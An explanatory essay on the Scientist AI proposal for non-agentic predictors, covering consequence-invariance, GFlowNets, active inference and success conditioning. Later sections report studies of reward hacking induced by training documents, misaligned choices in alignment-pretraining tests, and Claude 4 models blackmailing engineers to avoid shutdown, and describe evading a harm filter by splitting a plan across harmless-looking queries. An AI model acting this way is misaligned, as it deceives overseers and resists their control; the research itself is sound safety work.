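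*Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues, 2023) proves that changing the rewards removes this restriction. The method fixes a backward policy, a rule that divides each object's weight among the ways of reaching it, and adds the logarithm of each share to the reward for the corresponding step. In the example, each path to AB receives an additional reward of log ½, so the two paths have a combined weight of ½ + ½ = 1, the same as AA. At a temperature of 1, the best policy in this reinforcement learning problem is exactly the GFlowNet's policy.

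They also proved that the value of any policy in this problem equals log Z minus the KL divergence between its distribution over paths and the target distribution, just as in the one-step case. The training steps can also match, because the gradient of trajectory balance, a common GFlowNet loss, is a policy gradient up to a constant factor when the network learns from its own samples.

Later papers extended the link. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024) found that many established GFlowNet objectives are equivalent to known maximum entropy algorithms. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) connected GFlowNets to ordinary reinforcement learning, which has no entropy term, through the task of estimating how well a random policy performs.

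The equivalence is useful in practice. Tiapkin and colleagues adjusted the rewards of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and compared it with GFlowNet methods. On artificial grids, the reinforcement learning algorithm learned the target distribution faster when all the methods used the same fixed backward policy. In a search for molecules that bind to a particular protein, it found more distinct groups of high-reward molecules than the GFlowNet methods did. Changing the backward policy during training can speed up the GFlowNet methods, but Tiapkin and colleagues' theorem does not cover that case.

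The theorem avoids the gamble problem because construction is deterministic. Adding A to a molecule always produces a molecule with A added, and no patient, reader or market responds along the way, so the theorem doesn't imply that every GFlowNet is an agent in the world. It does show that a system's goals depend on where R comes from, not on whether the system is labeled "GFlowNet" or "reinforcement learning". In the molecule experiments, R came from a model that predicted how well a molecule would bind.

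### Language models that aim for a distribution

Developers have recently applied the same idea to language models that reason at length. *FlowRL* (2025) trains a model to match a distribution shaped by the reward, instead of maximizing the reward, to prevent mode collapse, in which the model abandons all but a few ways of solving a problem. The classical remedy is an entropy bonus, but according to the paper it has too little influence when a chain of reasoning exceeds 8,000 tokens.

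*GFlowRL* (2026) likewise uses a GFlowNet objective, with a target based on a reference model and weighted by reward. It contrasts this with GRPO, which optimizes expected reward. Suppose a model starts with a 0.3 probability of solving a problem correctly by algebra and a 0.1 probability of solving it correctly by geometry, and both solutions earn the same reward. Because the rewards are equal, the one-step formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so algebra remains three times as likely as geometry. Under pure reward maximization, keeping both solutions does not increase expected reward, so training may eliminate either one.

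A model that preserves several lines of reasoning is less likely to depend on a single quirk of its reward function, but the target still favors whatever earns reward. *GFlowRL* also covers red-teaming, where one model writes prompts designed to make another misbehave. If the reward measures how well the attacks work, matching the reward-weighted distribution produces a wide range of working attacks instead of many copies of one. If anything, I expect this variety to make the system more capable of causing harm.

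### Belief and action under one quantity

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, uses a single quantity for both belief and action. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, proposed that living things act and perceive so as to reduce their free energy. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* gives the formula

F = KL(Q ‖ P(x given o)) − log P(o)

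where o is what the organism senses, x is the hidden cause, P is the organism's model of the world, and Q is its current belief about x. An organism can reduce F by changing its belief, which moves Q toward the posterior. It can also act so that it senses something its model rates as more probable, which reduces −log P(o), known as surprise. These are the same two routes to a lower loss, better description and different data, that appeared in the two-term gradient.

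The goal is part of the model P. Suppose an animal's model gives a 90% probability to feeling warm and 10% to feeling cold. If its beliefs about the causes are already exact, F is 2.30 when it feels cold and 0.11 when it feels warm, so it can reduce F by walking to a warmer place. In the theory, the animal keeps its 90% expectation of warmth when it feels cold, whereas a predictor that kept recording cold would lower that estimate.

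Friston and colleagues simulated an agent with a prior expectation that it would travel along a Lorenz attractor, a looping and chaotic path. Left to itself, the environment would have stopped all motion. The expectation was held with such high confidence that the mismatch mostly led to action instead of a change of belief, and the agent followed the looping path even when outside forces pushed it. With action switched off, it only wandered around a resting point. The researchers emphasize that their method uses no reward or utility. But they specified the desired states as prior expectations, and Murphy notes that a prior proportional to exp(reward) encourages the same goal-directed behavior that control as inference does.

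How a theory represents goals affects whether anyone can trust the system's predictions. In *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) found that control as inference keeps its model of the world unbiased by adding goals as separate variables, whereas active inference builds goals into the model, which then overpredicts preferred outcomes. But active inference gives agents a reason to seek informative observations, while control as inference only makes their exploration more random.

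Planning complicates the claim that belief and action reduce the same quantity. Future observations haven't arrived, so later versions of the theory choose actions by expected free energy, which averages over what the agent might observe. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, define it as the gap between predicted and preferred states, plus the expected unpredictability of observations, minus what the agent expects to learn about its model. They recover this quantity from ordinary free energy by adding further priors. Those priors depend on the beliefs being computed, whereas an ordinary prior is fixed beforehand. They note that "updated prior" would be a more accurate name than "posterior" for the resulting distribution over plans, since it doesn't depend on any new observation.

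### Evidence, outcomes and the power to act

A system can therefore match a posterior and still have a goal. Whether it does depends partly on what the likelihood evaluates. For the ten clinic records, the likelihood evaluated events that had already happened. Engineers in clinics A and B could instead use the one-step formula to decide how often the computer should announce "high risk", with a uniform prior, the recovery rates as rewards and β = 0.1. The resulting "posterior" would announce "high risk" for 82% of patients in clinic A and 18% in clinic B. These percentages depend on how the nurses respond to the announcement, so this "posterior" is not consequence-independent.

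A frozen reward model can hide this dependence. If engineers fit r(y) to a set of human ratings and never update it, the target π* stays the same however readers later react. The target then passes the test for consequence-independence, as the planner with fixed beliefs did, but it still assigns some answers more probability because of the reaction the reward model predicts.

It also matters whether the system can act on the world. Even a likelihood that scores only evidence can reward influence if the system can change which evidence arrives. A likelihood that scores outcomes, however, can be harmless in a system that only reports. For example, suppose the computer in each clinic announced for a random half of patients. The probability that a patient who recovered had received an announcement would be 0.80/(0.80 + 0.65), or 55%, in clinic A and 43% in clinic B. These probabilities describe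 the past, although someone could use them to choose a plan.

Engineers could also train the program to imitate the announcements in the records of recovered patients. It would then announce for 55% of the next patients in clinic A. If they repeated this with each new group of patients, the odds of an announcement in clinic A would grow by a factor of 0.80/0.65 every round. After ten rounds, the program would announce for 89% of patients in clinic A and 7% in clinic B. Each round trains the program to match a correct posterior about past actions, and together the rounds train it to maximize recoveries.

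## How does the Scientist AI proposal define training that ignores consequences?

The repeated imitation in clinic A showed that a safe-looking target is not enough. Bengio and colleagues also restrict how training may approach the target. They state this restriction both in ordinary language and as a mathematical symmetry.

### The rule in words

Requirement 3.36 of the Scientist AI proposal applies to the objective that training minimizes, the rule that updates the predictor, and the rule for choosing which saved version to keep. None of these may reward, penalize, rank or select a predictor because of the realized, predicted or desired effects of releasing its answers.

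In clinic A, engineers would reward realized effects if they gave the program a point for each recovery, and predicted effects if they scored its answers with a frozen model of how nurses react. They would reward desired effects if they gave a bonus for forecasts that a manager hopes will prompt more visits. The rule removes the steering term from the two-part gradient for performative prediction, even when engineers compute that term from a model of the world.

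Bengio and colleagues forbid engineers from choosing between saved versions of a predictor by how accurate their forecasts were in use, because the forecasts may have been accurate partly by causing the events they described. LawZero gives the example of a footballer on Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. If one version has the lower loss on the original records but another made more accurate forecasts during a month of use, ordinary engineering practice would favor the second, but this rule forbids choosing it for that reason.

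The rule also forbids rewards for good effects, such as preventing an accident, since these too would teach a predictor to choose answers by their results. In the proposal, the code around the predictor is meant to prevent harm by applying explicit criteria that people can audit.

### Predicting harm without a reward for preventing it

A predictor trained under this rule still learns about consequences. Bengio and colleagues require a minimum share of the training weight to go to questions about whether releasing an answer would cause harm. Whether training ignores consequences depends on how it scores the answers to those questions.

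Suppose the posterior gives an announced patient in clinic B a 50% chance of recovery. If a predictor answers 80%, its expected log loss is 0.22 higher than if it answers 50%. An answer of 20% has the same extra loss. The high answer might encourage announcements that spread infection and the low one might prevent them, but the loss depends only on how far the answer is from the posterior, so it would be the same if nobody read the forecast.

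In the first clinic example, giving one outcome extra weight moved the best forecast away from 67%. Doubling the weight of the whole question, whatever the outcome, would leave the best forecast at 67% and only make errors on that question count for more in training.

The rule gives a predictor no reason to seek information either. Fornasiere and colleagues consider two theories that fit all past observations equally well. A human scientist might run an experiment to decide between them, but Scientist AI would average over both, because its training never rewards it for bringing about the observation that would distinguish them.

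### Keeping forecasts from rewriting the past

Training on questions about the future creates another problem. A predictor's forecasts should agree with its beliefs about the past, but training can fix a disagreement by changing either one. Suppose a predictor's explanation of the records from clinic B implies that half of visited patients recover, but it forecasts an 80% chance that the next visited patient will recover. Training could remove the mismatch by lowering the forecast or by changing the explanation to one in which visits are safe.

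Bengio and colleagues suggest an objective that blocks the change of explanation:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

Here Q is the predictor, D is the dataset, and J is the loss. Q_past is the predictor's answers about the data, their causes and the mechanisms that explain them, and Q_future is its answers about later events. The stop-gradient, sg, lets a calculation use a number without letting training adjust that number through the calculation. The future part of the loss can therefore move the 80% forecast toward 50% but cannot move the explanation toward 80%.

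This works only if the future follows the same causal mechanisms as the past, because the predictor applies its explanation of the records to new cases. The proposal makes that a separate requirement. A stop-gradient also doesn't fully separate the two kinds of question if one neural network answers both, because correcting a forecast during training changes weights that the network also uses to explain the past. Bengio and colleagues present the split as sufficient to satisfy the verbal version of the rule, but they have not analyzed whether it satisfies the mathematical version.

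### Relabeling the future

Fornasiere and colleagues describe a goal-directed agent as one that breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. Consequence-invariance formalizes this idea in terms of what would change if equally probable futures were swapped.

A possible world here is a complete assignment of true or false to every statement in the model, together with the random events behind them. Its past includes the dataset, everything that might have caused the dataset, and the causal laws. The forecasts that the system releases belong to the future. Definition 5.1 considers every relabeling σ that pairs possible worlds one to one and meets two conditions:

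- each world keeps its past
- every event has the same prior probability as the event that replaces it

If everyone knows that a patient has a 65% chance of recovery, the uncertainty can be represented as a draw from 20 equally likely tickets. The patient recovers on tickets 1 to 13 and does not recover on tickets 14 to 20. One relabeling exchanges tickets 1 to 7 with tickets 14 to 20. It replaces the event "the patient recovers" with the event "the ticket is between 8 and 20", which also covers 13 tickets. No relabeling can replace recovery with non-recovery, because recovery covers 13 tickets and non-recovery covers only 7. In general, a relabeling can exchange only futures that are equally probable given the past.

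Definition 5.2 applies the idea at three levels. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every relabeling σ, whenever the predictor can take both questions. Here Q(y | x) is the probability it gives to y in context x, and σy and σx are the relabeled versions. An invariant predictor must give the same probability to recovery and to a ticket between 8 and 20. If it raised the probability of recovery to 80% and left the ticket range at 65%, it would fail.

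An objective is invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ), where σQ is the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the relabeled one. Such an objective therefore assigns the same loss to errors of the same size on matching events. A training process is invariant if relabeling both the predictor before an update and the predictor after it leaves the probability of that update unchanged.

Under Requirement 5.4, the objective and the training process must be invariant, but the predictor need not be. A randomly initialized network will almost certainly make lopsided errors, so no realistic training run could begin with an invariant predictor.

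An objective can meet this demand by averaging the predictor's disagreement with the posterior over many questions, giving each question the same weight as its relabeled versions. If engineers put extra weight on a question about harm, they must put the same weight on its relabeled versions. Bengio and colleagues state that training with such weights satisfies Requirement 5.4 automatically. This is clear for the objective but less clear for the training process, because a network may learn faster about a common phrase than about a long description of an equally probable event. Two predictors with matching errors would then have the same loss but improve at different rates.

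The test for consequence-independence changes how the world responds and checks whether the target changes. The test for consequence-invariance keeps beliefs about the world's response fixed and swaps outcomes within those beliefs, so it can detect a preference that doesn't depend on how the world actually responds. The planner with fixed beliefs passed the consequence-independence test, but an objective that rewarded the recoveries the planner expected would still score some equally probable futures higher than others.

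### Why the posterior is invariant

Proposition 5.3 states that the Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant. The proof takes a few lines. Write P₀ for the prior and P for the posterior after the dataset D. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(σy | σx) = P₀(σy and σx and D) ÷ P₀(σx and D)

The dataset belongs to the past, which σ leaves alone, so D and σD are the same event. Substituting σD gives

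P(σy | σx) = P₀(σy and σx and σD) ÷ P₀(σx and σD)

Every event on the right is now a relabeled one. Since σ preserves prior probabilities, removing it changes neither the top nor the bottom of the fraction:

P(σy | σx) = P₀(y and x and D) ÷ P₀(x and D) = P(y | x)

The result holds for any prior and any dataset for which these probabilities exist. This generality is also a weakness, because the proof applies to unreasonable priors as well as reasonable ones.

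Invariance also does not make a predictor useful. A predictor that answers 50% to every question is invariant, because relabeling a question cannot change the answer. Accuracy must come from requiring the posterior to be the only minimum of the training objective.

The proof also leaves out questions about interventions, which matter because the proposal treats a released forecast as an intervention, written do(·). The formal language in which Bengio and colleagues define their model cannot express these questions. They suggest representing an intervention as conditioning on an additional variable, but leave the details to later work. Until those details exist, the proposition covers only what the posterior predicts after observing a forecast, not after someone sets one.

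### Why a preference breaks the symmetry

Claim 5.5 connects the two versions of the rule. Bengio and colleagues argue that an objective is not consequence-invariant if it rewards a predictor for bringing about certain futures.

Consider two equally accurate predictors, Q₁ and Q₂. Releasing Q₁'s answers makes event E₁ more likely than E₂, although the two events had the same prior probability. The objective prefers E₁, so it gives Q₁ the lower loss:

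J(Q₁) < J(Q₂)

Now let σ exchange the two events. The relabeled Q₁ brings about the wrong event, so an objective that still prefers E₁ must reverse its ranking:

J(σQ₂) < J(σQ₁)

If the objective were invariant, relabeling would leave both losses unchanged, which would mean J(Q₂) < J(Q₁). That contradicts the original ranking, so the objective cannot be invariant.

The relabeling has to exchange the released forecasts as well as the outcomes. If it changes only random events and leaves every forecast alone, an event and its replacement are equally probable under each possible forecast, so there is no steering to detect. A relabeling that exchanges forecasts must still preserve the prior, so the argument depends on what the prior assumes about the forecasts the system will release.

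Bengio and colleagues present the claim as an argument about a typical class of violations and do not specify exactly how the two requirements relate. The requirements sometimes differ. For example, if engineers mistakenly doubled the log loss on heads for a fair coin, their objective would no longer treat heads and tails alike. It would fail the mathematical test even though nobody had selected a predictor for its effects.

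### A walk that follows its forecasts

An example in the paper makes the symmetry concrete. A marker on a number line starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the system releases a forecast of the chance that the marker will move right. The marker then moves right with exactly that chance, except that the chance can never fall below 25% or rise above 75%. (The formula in the paper has its inequality reversed, which would make the forecasts self-defeating, but the surrounding text requires the version given here.)

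Any forecast from 25% to 75% is therefore correct once the system releases it. Accuracy alone doesn't determine which one it releases, so a system free to choose could move the marker without ever making a false forecast.

The relabeling in this example is a mirror. It flips the random events and turns every forecast q into 1 − q, so each walk to the right becomes an equally probable walk to the left. An invariant predictor must then satisfy

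Q(right | at z) = Q(left | at −z) = 1 − Q(right | at −z)

Define the bias b(z) as Q(right | at z) − ½, which is positive when the forecast pushes the marker right. The equation becomes

b(−z) = −b(z)

Mathematicians call such a function odd. The push at −1 must be equal in strength and opposite in direction to the push at +1, and there can be no push at 0. The table applies this condition to four ways of choosing forecasts.

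| Forecasts | Bias at −1 | Bias at +1 | Satisfies the mirror condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% everywhere | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Push toward +3 | +¼ | +¼ | No |
| Push toward 0 | +¼ | −¼ | Yes |
| Push away from 0 | −¼ | +¼ | Yes |

An invariant predictor cannot hold the marker near +3, because doing so requires pushing right from both −1 and +1. For the same reason, it cannot hold the marker near any other fixed target except 0.

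Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the exception at 0, which is large. With forecasts of 50% everywhere, the marker is within two steps of 0 after 100 steps about 24% of the time. If the forecasts always push it toward 0 as strongly as possible, the figure is about 96%. Zero is special only because the marker starts there. If it started at 5, the symmetry would be around 5, and the exception would be forecasts that steer the marker back to 5. This particular symmetry therefore rules out steering the marker to a chosen new place, but not keeping it near its starting point.

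In a variation, the positions form a ring with a starting point chosen at random after deployment. Relabelings can now rotate the ring, so an invariant predictor must give the same forecast at every position and cannot aim for any one of them. Bengio and colleagues state that this relabeling changes only random events. But if forecasts differ between positions, the relabeling must rotate them too, for the reason given under Claim 5.5, so this protection also depends on the prior over forecasts.

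How well the idea works outside such examples depends on how many useful symmetries the world has, which Bengio and colleagues call a critical caveat but do not analyze. A relabeling must preserve the logic of the entire world, so it can rarely just swap a statement with its opposite. The protection is strongest when many relabelings move an event to separate, equally probable alternatives that the predictor's questions can describe. If the past already determines an event, no relabeling moves it, so invariance does not constrain the predictor's answer.

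Someone still has to decide which of the many correct forecasts to release. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) leaves this choice to the code around the predictor, since the posterior is unique. Bengio and colleagues allow that code to select the safer forecast under audited rules. Fornasiere and colleagues also mention ignoring consequences when choosing, for example by taking the forecast that commits least about the future, which here would be 50%.

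### When someone chooses the prior or the data for their effects

The mirror relabeling preserves the prior only because the example assumes a uniform prior over the forecasts that the system might release. If the prior instead assigned probability 1 to the system releasing forecasts that push the marker toward +3, the mirror would not preserve the prior and so would not count as a valid relabeling. The posterior would then predict a 75% chance of a step to the right from every position below 3, and it would still be invariant under Proposition 5.3. Bengio and colleagues conclude from a similar case that any definition the posterior always satisfies must be sensitive to the prior.

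A skewed prior could do the same in the clinics. An engineer at clinic B who wants more announcements might choose a prior equivalent to having already seen 90 recoveries and 10 failures among visited patients. If ten real patients then receive visits and five recover, the posterior chance of recovery after a visit would be 6/12, or 50%, with a uniform prior, but 95/110, or 86%, with the engineer's. Training toward 86% could satisfy both requirements, because the engineer favored an outcome before training began, and nothing in the objective, the updates or the choice of saved version refers to that outcome.

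Bengio and colleagues therefore assume a neutral prior. They intend a broad one, such as a prior that favors causal models with short descriptions. Such a prior should assign little probability to the machinery for a complicated harmful plan. This still leaves some choices open, since the length of a description depends on the language it is written in.

The Scientist AI proposal also considers a posterior that explains the data by positing a hidden malicious agent. According to the proposal, such an explanation would show up when people asked the predictor to explain its data, and it would raise the predicted risk of harm, so the surrounding code would withhold more answers. This reply helps if the explanation openly predicts harm, but not with the engineer's prior, which makes a harmful action look safe. That code relies on the same predictor, and the paper's safety results also measure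 danger by the posterior instead of the true risk.

Selective data can have a similar effect without any false records. Suppose 20 patients received visits and ten recovered, but someone passes on the records of only nine who recovered and one who did not. With a uniform prior, the estimated chance of recovery is 11/22, or 50%, from the full records and 10/12, or 83%, from the selected ones. Labeling each record with its source would not reveal the problem, because the remaining records are all accurate.

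The paper's model offers a partial defense against filtered records. It includes variables for which statement became each observation, so a posterior could in principle account for the filtering and correct for it. That would require a prior that gives filtering a non-negligible probability, and some evidence of how the filtering happened. Bengio and colleagues think that curating data to produce a particular effect after deployment would be difficult, and that it would be very unlikely to happen by accident. Their analysis does not cover deliberate attacks of this kind.

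### Proofs, assumptions and tests

Bengio and colleagues use "proposition" and "theorem" only for results that follow from their definitions, and "claim" and "assumption" for arguments that rest partly on judgment. By that standard, they prove that the posterior is invariant and argue informally that rewarding outcomes breaks invariance. They assume a neutral prior and neutral data. Requirement 5.4 is a specification for engineers to meet, and the paper gives no training algorithm that provably meets it. They also use the invariance of training as an informal reason to expect one factor in their bound on dangerous predictors to be small.

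Testing cannot easily establish whether a predictor satisfies the symmetry. To show a violation, a tester has to find a valid relabeling that moves the relevant events, then compare the predictor's answers to both versions of a question. Failing to find a violation proves little, since the tester may have missed the relabeling that matters. Bengio and colleagues call the requirement strong and hard to certify from a system's outputs, and they expect it may eventually need a weaker form. They are more confident that engineers can build an invariant objective by design. Inspecting the training code for forbidden signals is simpler, but it checks only the rule as stated in words, not the symmetry.

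The paper reports no experiments on a predictor trained this way. LawZero's July announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and says the team has proposed experiments to test them. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March that the work was underway and that they planned to evaluate each component at increasing scale. According to Be Giant's article *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

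## Can such a predictor still supply plans when it is asked for them?

Yes. Consequence-invariance restricts how engineers train a predictor, but people can still ask it how to reach a goal, and an accurate answer is a plan. A model trained on human writing can also produce goal-directed text that nobody requested, because the people who wrote its data had goals. LawZero's proposal has one remedy for requested plans and another for unrequested goal-directed text.

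### Working backward from success

Suppose a chemical process has three steps with ten options each, which makes 1,000 possible recipes. One recipe works 90% of the time, and each of the others works once in 10,000 attempts. A chemist picks a recipe at random and the process works. A predictor is then asked which recipe the chemist used. By Bayes' rule, the good recipe has a weight of 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, and the other 999 together have a weight of about 0.0001, so the posterior puts 90% on the good recipe. This answer only describes what probably happened, but anyone who wants the process to work can use it as a plan.

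Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyzes the general method:

new probability of an action = old probability × P(success given the action) ÷ P(success)

The repeated imitation in clinic A followed this rule. Russo proved that when success is a yes-or-no outcome, acting on the new probabilities never lowers the success rate. For a single decision, the relative gain is the square of the ratio between the standard deviation of the actions' success rates and their mean. If clinic A starts by announcing "high risk" for a random half of patients, one round raises recoveries from 72.5% to 73.3%, a relative gain of (0.075/0.725)², or about 1%. The recipes' success rates vary far more relative to their mean, so one round raises the chemist's success rate from 0.1% to 81%.

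Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, proved that under mild conditions repeated rounds converge to the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy already takes. If the starting policy never announces, further rounds will never produce an announcement. This limit would probably matter less for Scientist AI, because a broad prior gives some probability even to actions that nobody has recorded.

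### Decision transformers and luck

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict each action in a fixed log from the earlier states and actions and the total reward that followed. To make it play well, a user enters a high total reward, and the network outputs the actions that usually precede one. It matched or beat the leading comparable offline methods on Atari games and other standard tasks. Because its training target depended only on the log, it passes the test for consequence-independence, even though it can be prompted to play for a high score.

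The method is too optimistic when high returns are due to luck. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example with three actions that appear equally often in the log. The safe action always pays 1. A gamble pays 1 half the time, but its losses are so large that it averages −2.5. The remaining action never pays exactly 1. Two-thirds of the records with a return of 1 come from the safe action and one-third from the gamble, so a model asked for a return of 1 gambles a third of the time. Its average return is ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 2.5 = −0.17, and more data would not help. Control as inference had the same flaw when it conditioned on success in a random environment.

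This is consistent with Russo's theorem. If success means a return of exactly 1, conditioning raises the probability of success from 50% to 83%. The theorem doesn't guarantee anything about the average return, which is a different goal. Russo likewise warns that counting every return above some threshold as a success can speed up improvement but lead away from the real objective.

Paster and colleagues proposed a remedy called ESPER. It clusters the records so that knowing a record's cluster doesn't help predict the environment's random events. It then replaces each record's return with the average return for its cluster, so a lucky gamble no longer looks like a good decision. On a scale where the best possible average is 1.0, ESPER raised the score from −0.02 to 1.0 on the gambling task, from 0.80 to 0.99 at Connect Four, and from 0.57 to 0.81 at the puzzle game 2048.

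A predictor that could answer questions about interventions would avoid the problem more directly. It would predict an average return of −2.5 after do(gamble) and 1 after do(safe action), and a few lines of code could pick the action with the higher return. Bengio and colleagues want their predictor to answer such questions, which would make it a better planning tool than a decision transformer.

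### Why the symmetry permits this

The invariance condition, Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx), relabels both the context x and the answer y, so if x names a goal, the relabeling changes the goal too.

The marker starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time, with forecasts of 50% everywhere. A predictor asked about the first step should give a 50% probability that it went right. If the question also specifies that the marker was at +3 after five steps, four steps must have gone right and one left, so the probability that the first went right is 4/5, or 80%. If the marker was at −3 instead, the probability that the first step went left is also 80%. The predictor satisfies the symmetry because it gives equally good directions to +3 and −3. It would violate the symmetry if it gave 80% for one goal and 60% for its mirror image.

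The predictor therefore gives plans for whichever goal is in the question, without favoring one mirrored goal over another. But most pairs of goals are not mirror images. Curing a disease and spreading it, for example, differ in how probable they are and in how much people have written about them. If the data contain more about spreading the disease, the predictor may give better plans for spreading it, which is consistent with invariance. LawZero writes that the predictor's training "does not thereby produce a saint" and accepts that the predictor has no moral preferences.

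### Text written by agents

A language model learns to continue text, and much text records people pursuing goals. If a prompt describes an AI that is about to lose power, the most likely continuation may be one in which the AI resists. The training target still depends only on a fixed body of text, not on consequences. Bengio and colleagues worry that models trained this way pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Three recent experiments tested whether text about AI in particular affects how models behave.

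In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied models at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way that defeats its purpose. The researchers continued training the models on one of two sets of synthetic documents, which described Claude either as prone to reward hacking or as never doing it, but contained no demonstrations of it. In the largest model of one series, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while the second lowered it to 3.5%. Another model in the series showed no increase. More realistic training afterward almost eliminated the increases in the most harmful behaviors, though some milder effects remained.

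In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. For two of the models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which AIs faced a difficult choice and took either the misaligned action or the aligned one. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. The documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the rest were held out. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

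| Training data | Scenarios like those in the documents | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a large effect that carried over to held-out scenarios, while the effect of adding bad examples was small and didn't carry over. But removing ordinary discussion of AI also helped on the held-out scenarios, which suggests that web text already contains enough bad examples to matter. After further training and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model with added bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, possibly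 because later training could target the behavior more easily. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, and their test, choosing between two written options, is much simpler than acting over many steps.

Larger models seem to have the same problem. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to gaps in safety training, which was almost entirely conversations. When the models had to act through software tools, they behaved as their original training text suggested AIs would. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, which fits this explanation. In one experiment, documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

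Training a model to predict fixed data can therefore make it tend to act as though it had goals. Before the first test, nobody had rewarded Tice and colleagues' models for the effects of their choices. The models had learned how AI assistants tend to behave in stories, articles and papers, and they behaved the same way when the prompt put them in that role.

### Recording that somebody said it

LawZero addresses imitation by sorting raw text into facts and attributed claims, a process it calls contextualization. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as facts. If an AI in a novel says that it will not let anyone shut it down, LawZero records only that the novel contains this line. LawZero expects this to weaken familiar tricks too, since "ignore all previous instructions" becomes the fact that somebody wrote those words.

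Training has to connect what people say with what is true. When the training data includes someone's claim that X, Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to consider "X is true" as part of the explanation for that claim. This gives it training in estimating whether claims are true in subjects with few direct measurements. Users ask for the probability that a statement is true rather than a continuation of their text.

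I suspect that returning probabilities instead of text matters more than the labels. Hu and colleagues' documents described Claude from the outside, much as a labeled record would, and they still changed what the models did. But those models were still trained to write text. A predictor that only returns probabilities could give 90% to "an AI in this position would resist shutdown" without resisting shutdown itself.

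Someone could still use the predictor as an imitator. The predictor has to learn how people write to explain its data, so outer code could query it for the probability of each possible next word in an assistant's reply, sample a word from those probabilities, and repeat. The result would be an ordinary chatbot, with whatever drives the predictor attributes to assistants. Contextualization can keep those drives out of answers about facts, but it can't prevent someone from building this loop.

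Even the protection for factual answers depends on two assumptions that Bengio and colleagues haven't tested. The first is that the posterior will favor explanations based on facts because such explanations account for many sources at once. The second is that the distinction between facts and claims will carry over to subjects with little direct evidence. They don't plan to build Scientist AI from an existing language model, but they suggest that fine-tuning one on contextualized data could show whether the approach makes models safer and better at reasoning.

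### Putting the goal in outer code

A system that acts needs a rule for choosing among plans. Bengio and colleagues put that rule in ordinary code around the predictor, where people can inspect it. To find a recipe, for example, the code could list candidates, get the predictor's estimates of success and harm for each, discard the dangerous ones and output the best of the rest. The goal would be written in the program, whereas in a chatbot trained on human approval it may be a tendency spread across billions of weights.

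The same code decides whether to release an answer. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% probability that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this number would cause harm, so the code returns "noprediction". Under the formal test, the system withholds the answer if answering would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by more than a threshold compared with staying silent. If the risk under silence were 0.1%, answering would multiply the odds of harm by about 430.

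This handles a single dangerous question well if the estimates are good. But a user could spread a plan over many questions that each look harmless. The predictor keeps no memory between questions, so the outer code would have to track the pattern. The guarantee from Bengio and colleagues covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself, not this kind of misuse.

### An honest answer that recommends an agent

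Critics of Scientist AI point to questions such as "How can cancer be cured?" An accurate answer might be a research program whose most effective step is building a powerful AI agent. The predictor's objective would not depend on whether anyone built the agent, but a reader who followed the advice would end up with the kind of system that Scientist AI is supposed to make unnecessary.

The check on released answers helps only if the designers have listed the relevant harm and the posterior reflects the danger. The check also compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent. If an answer would raise the chance that somebody builds a dangerous agent from 20% to 21%, the odds would rise by only about 6%, compared with the 430-fold increase for the toxin. A threshold that stops the toxin answer could easily let this one through. That may be reasonable for one answer,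 since withholding it would do little good, but small increases add up if the system advises many laboratories.

The outer code could also add a condition to every request, such as "without building an autonomous AI". This addresses the one dangerous step that the critics named. Someone still has to think of other dangerous steps, or the predictor has to classify them as harmful.

The objection shows that a predictor without goals isn't enough to make its users' plans safe. It doesn't show that the predictor has a goal, and Bengio and colleagues claim only the narrower kind of safety.

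### When another AI is the likeliest author

*Conditioning Predictive Models* considers a predictor that outputs text or other observations, such as the paper a researcher would publish next year. The danger is that the predictor may attribute an unusually good paper to an AI and write what that AI would write. The more impressive the requested output, the less likely it is that a human produced it. For example, an exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990, but from a machine by 2022.

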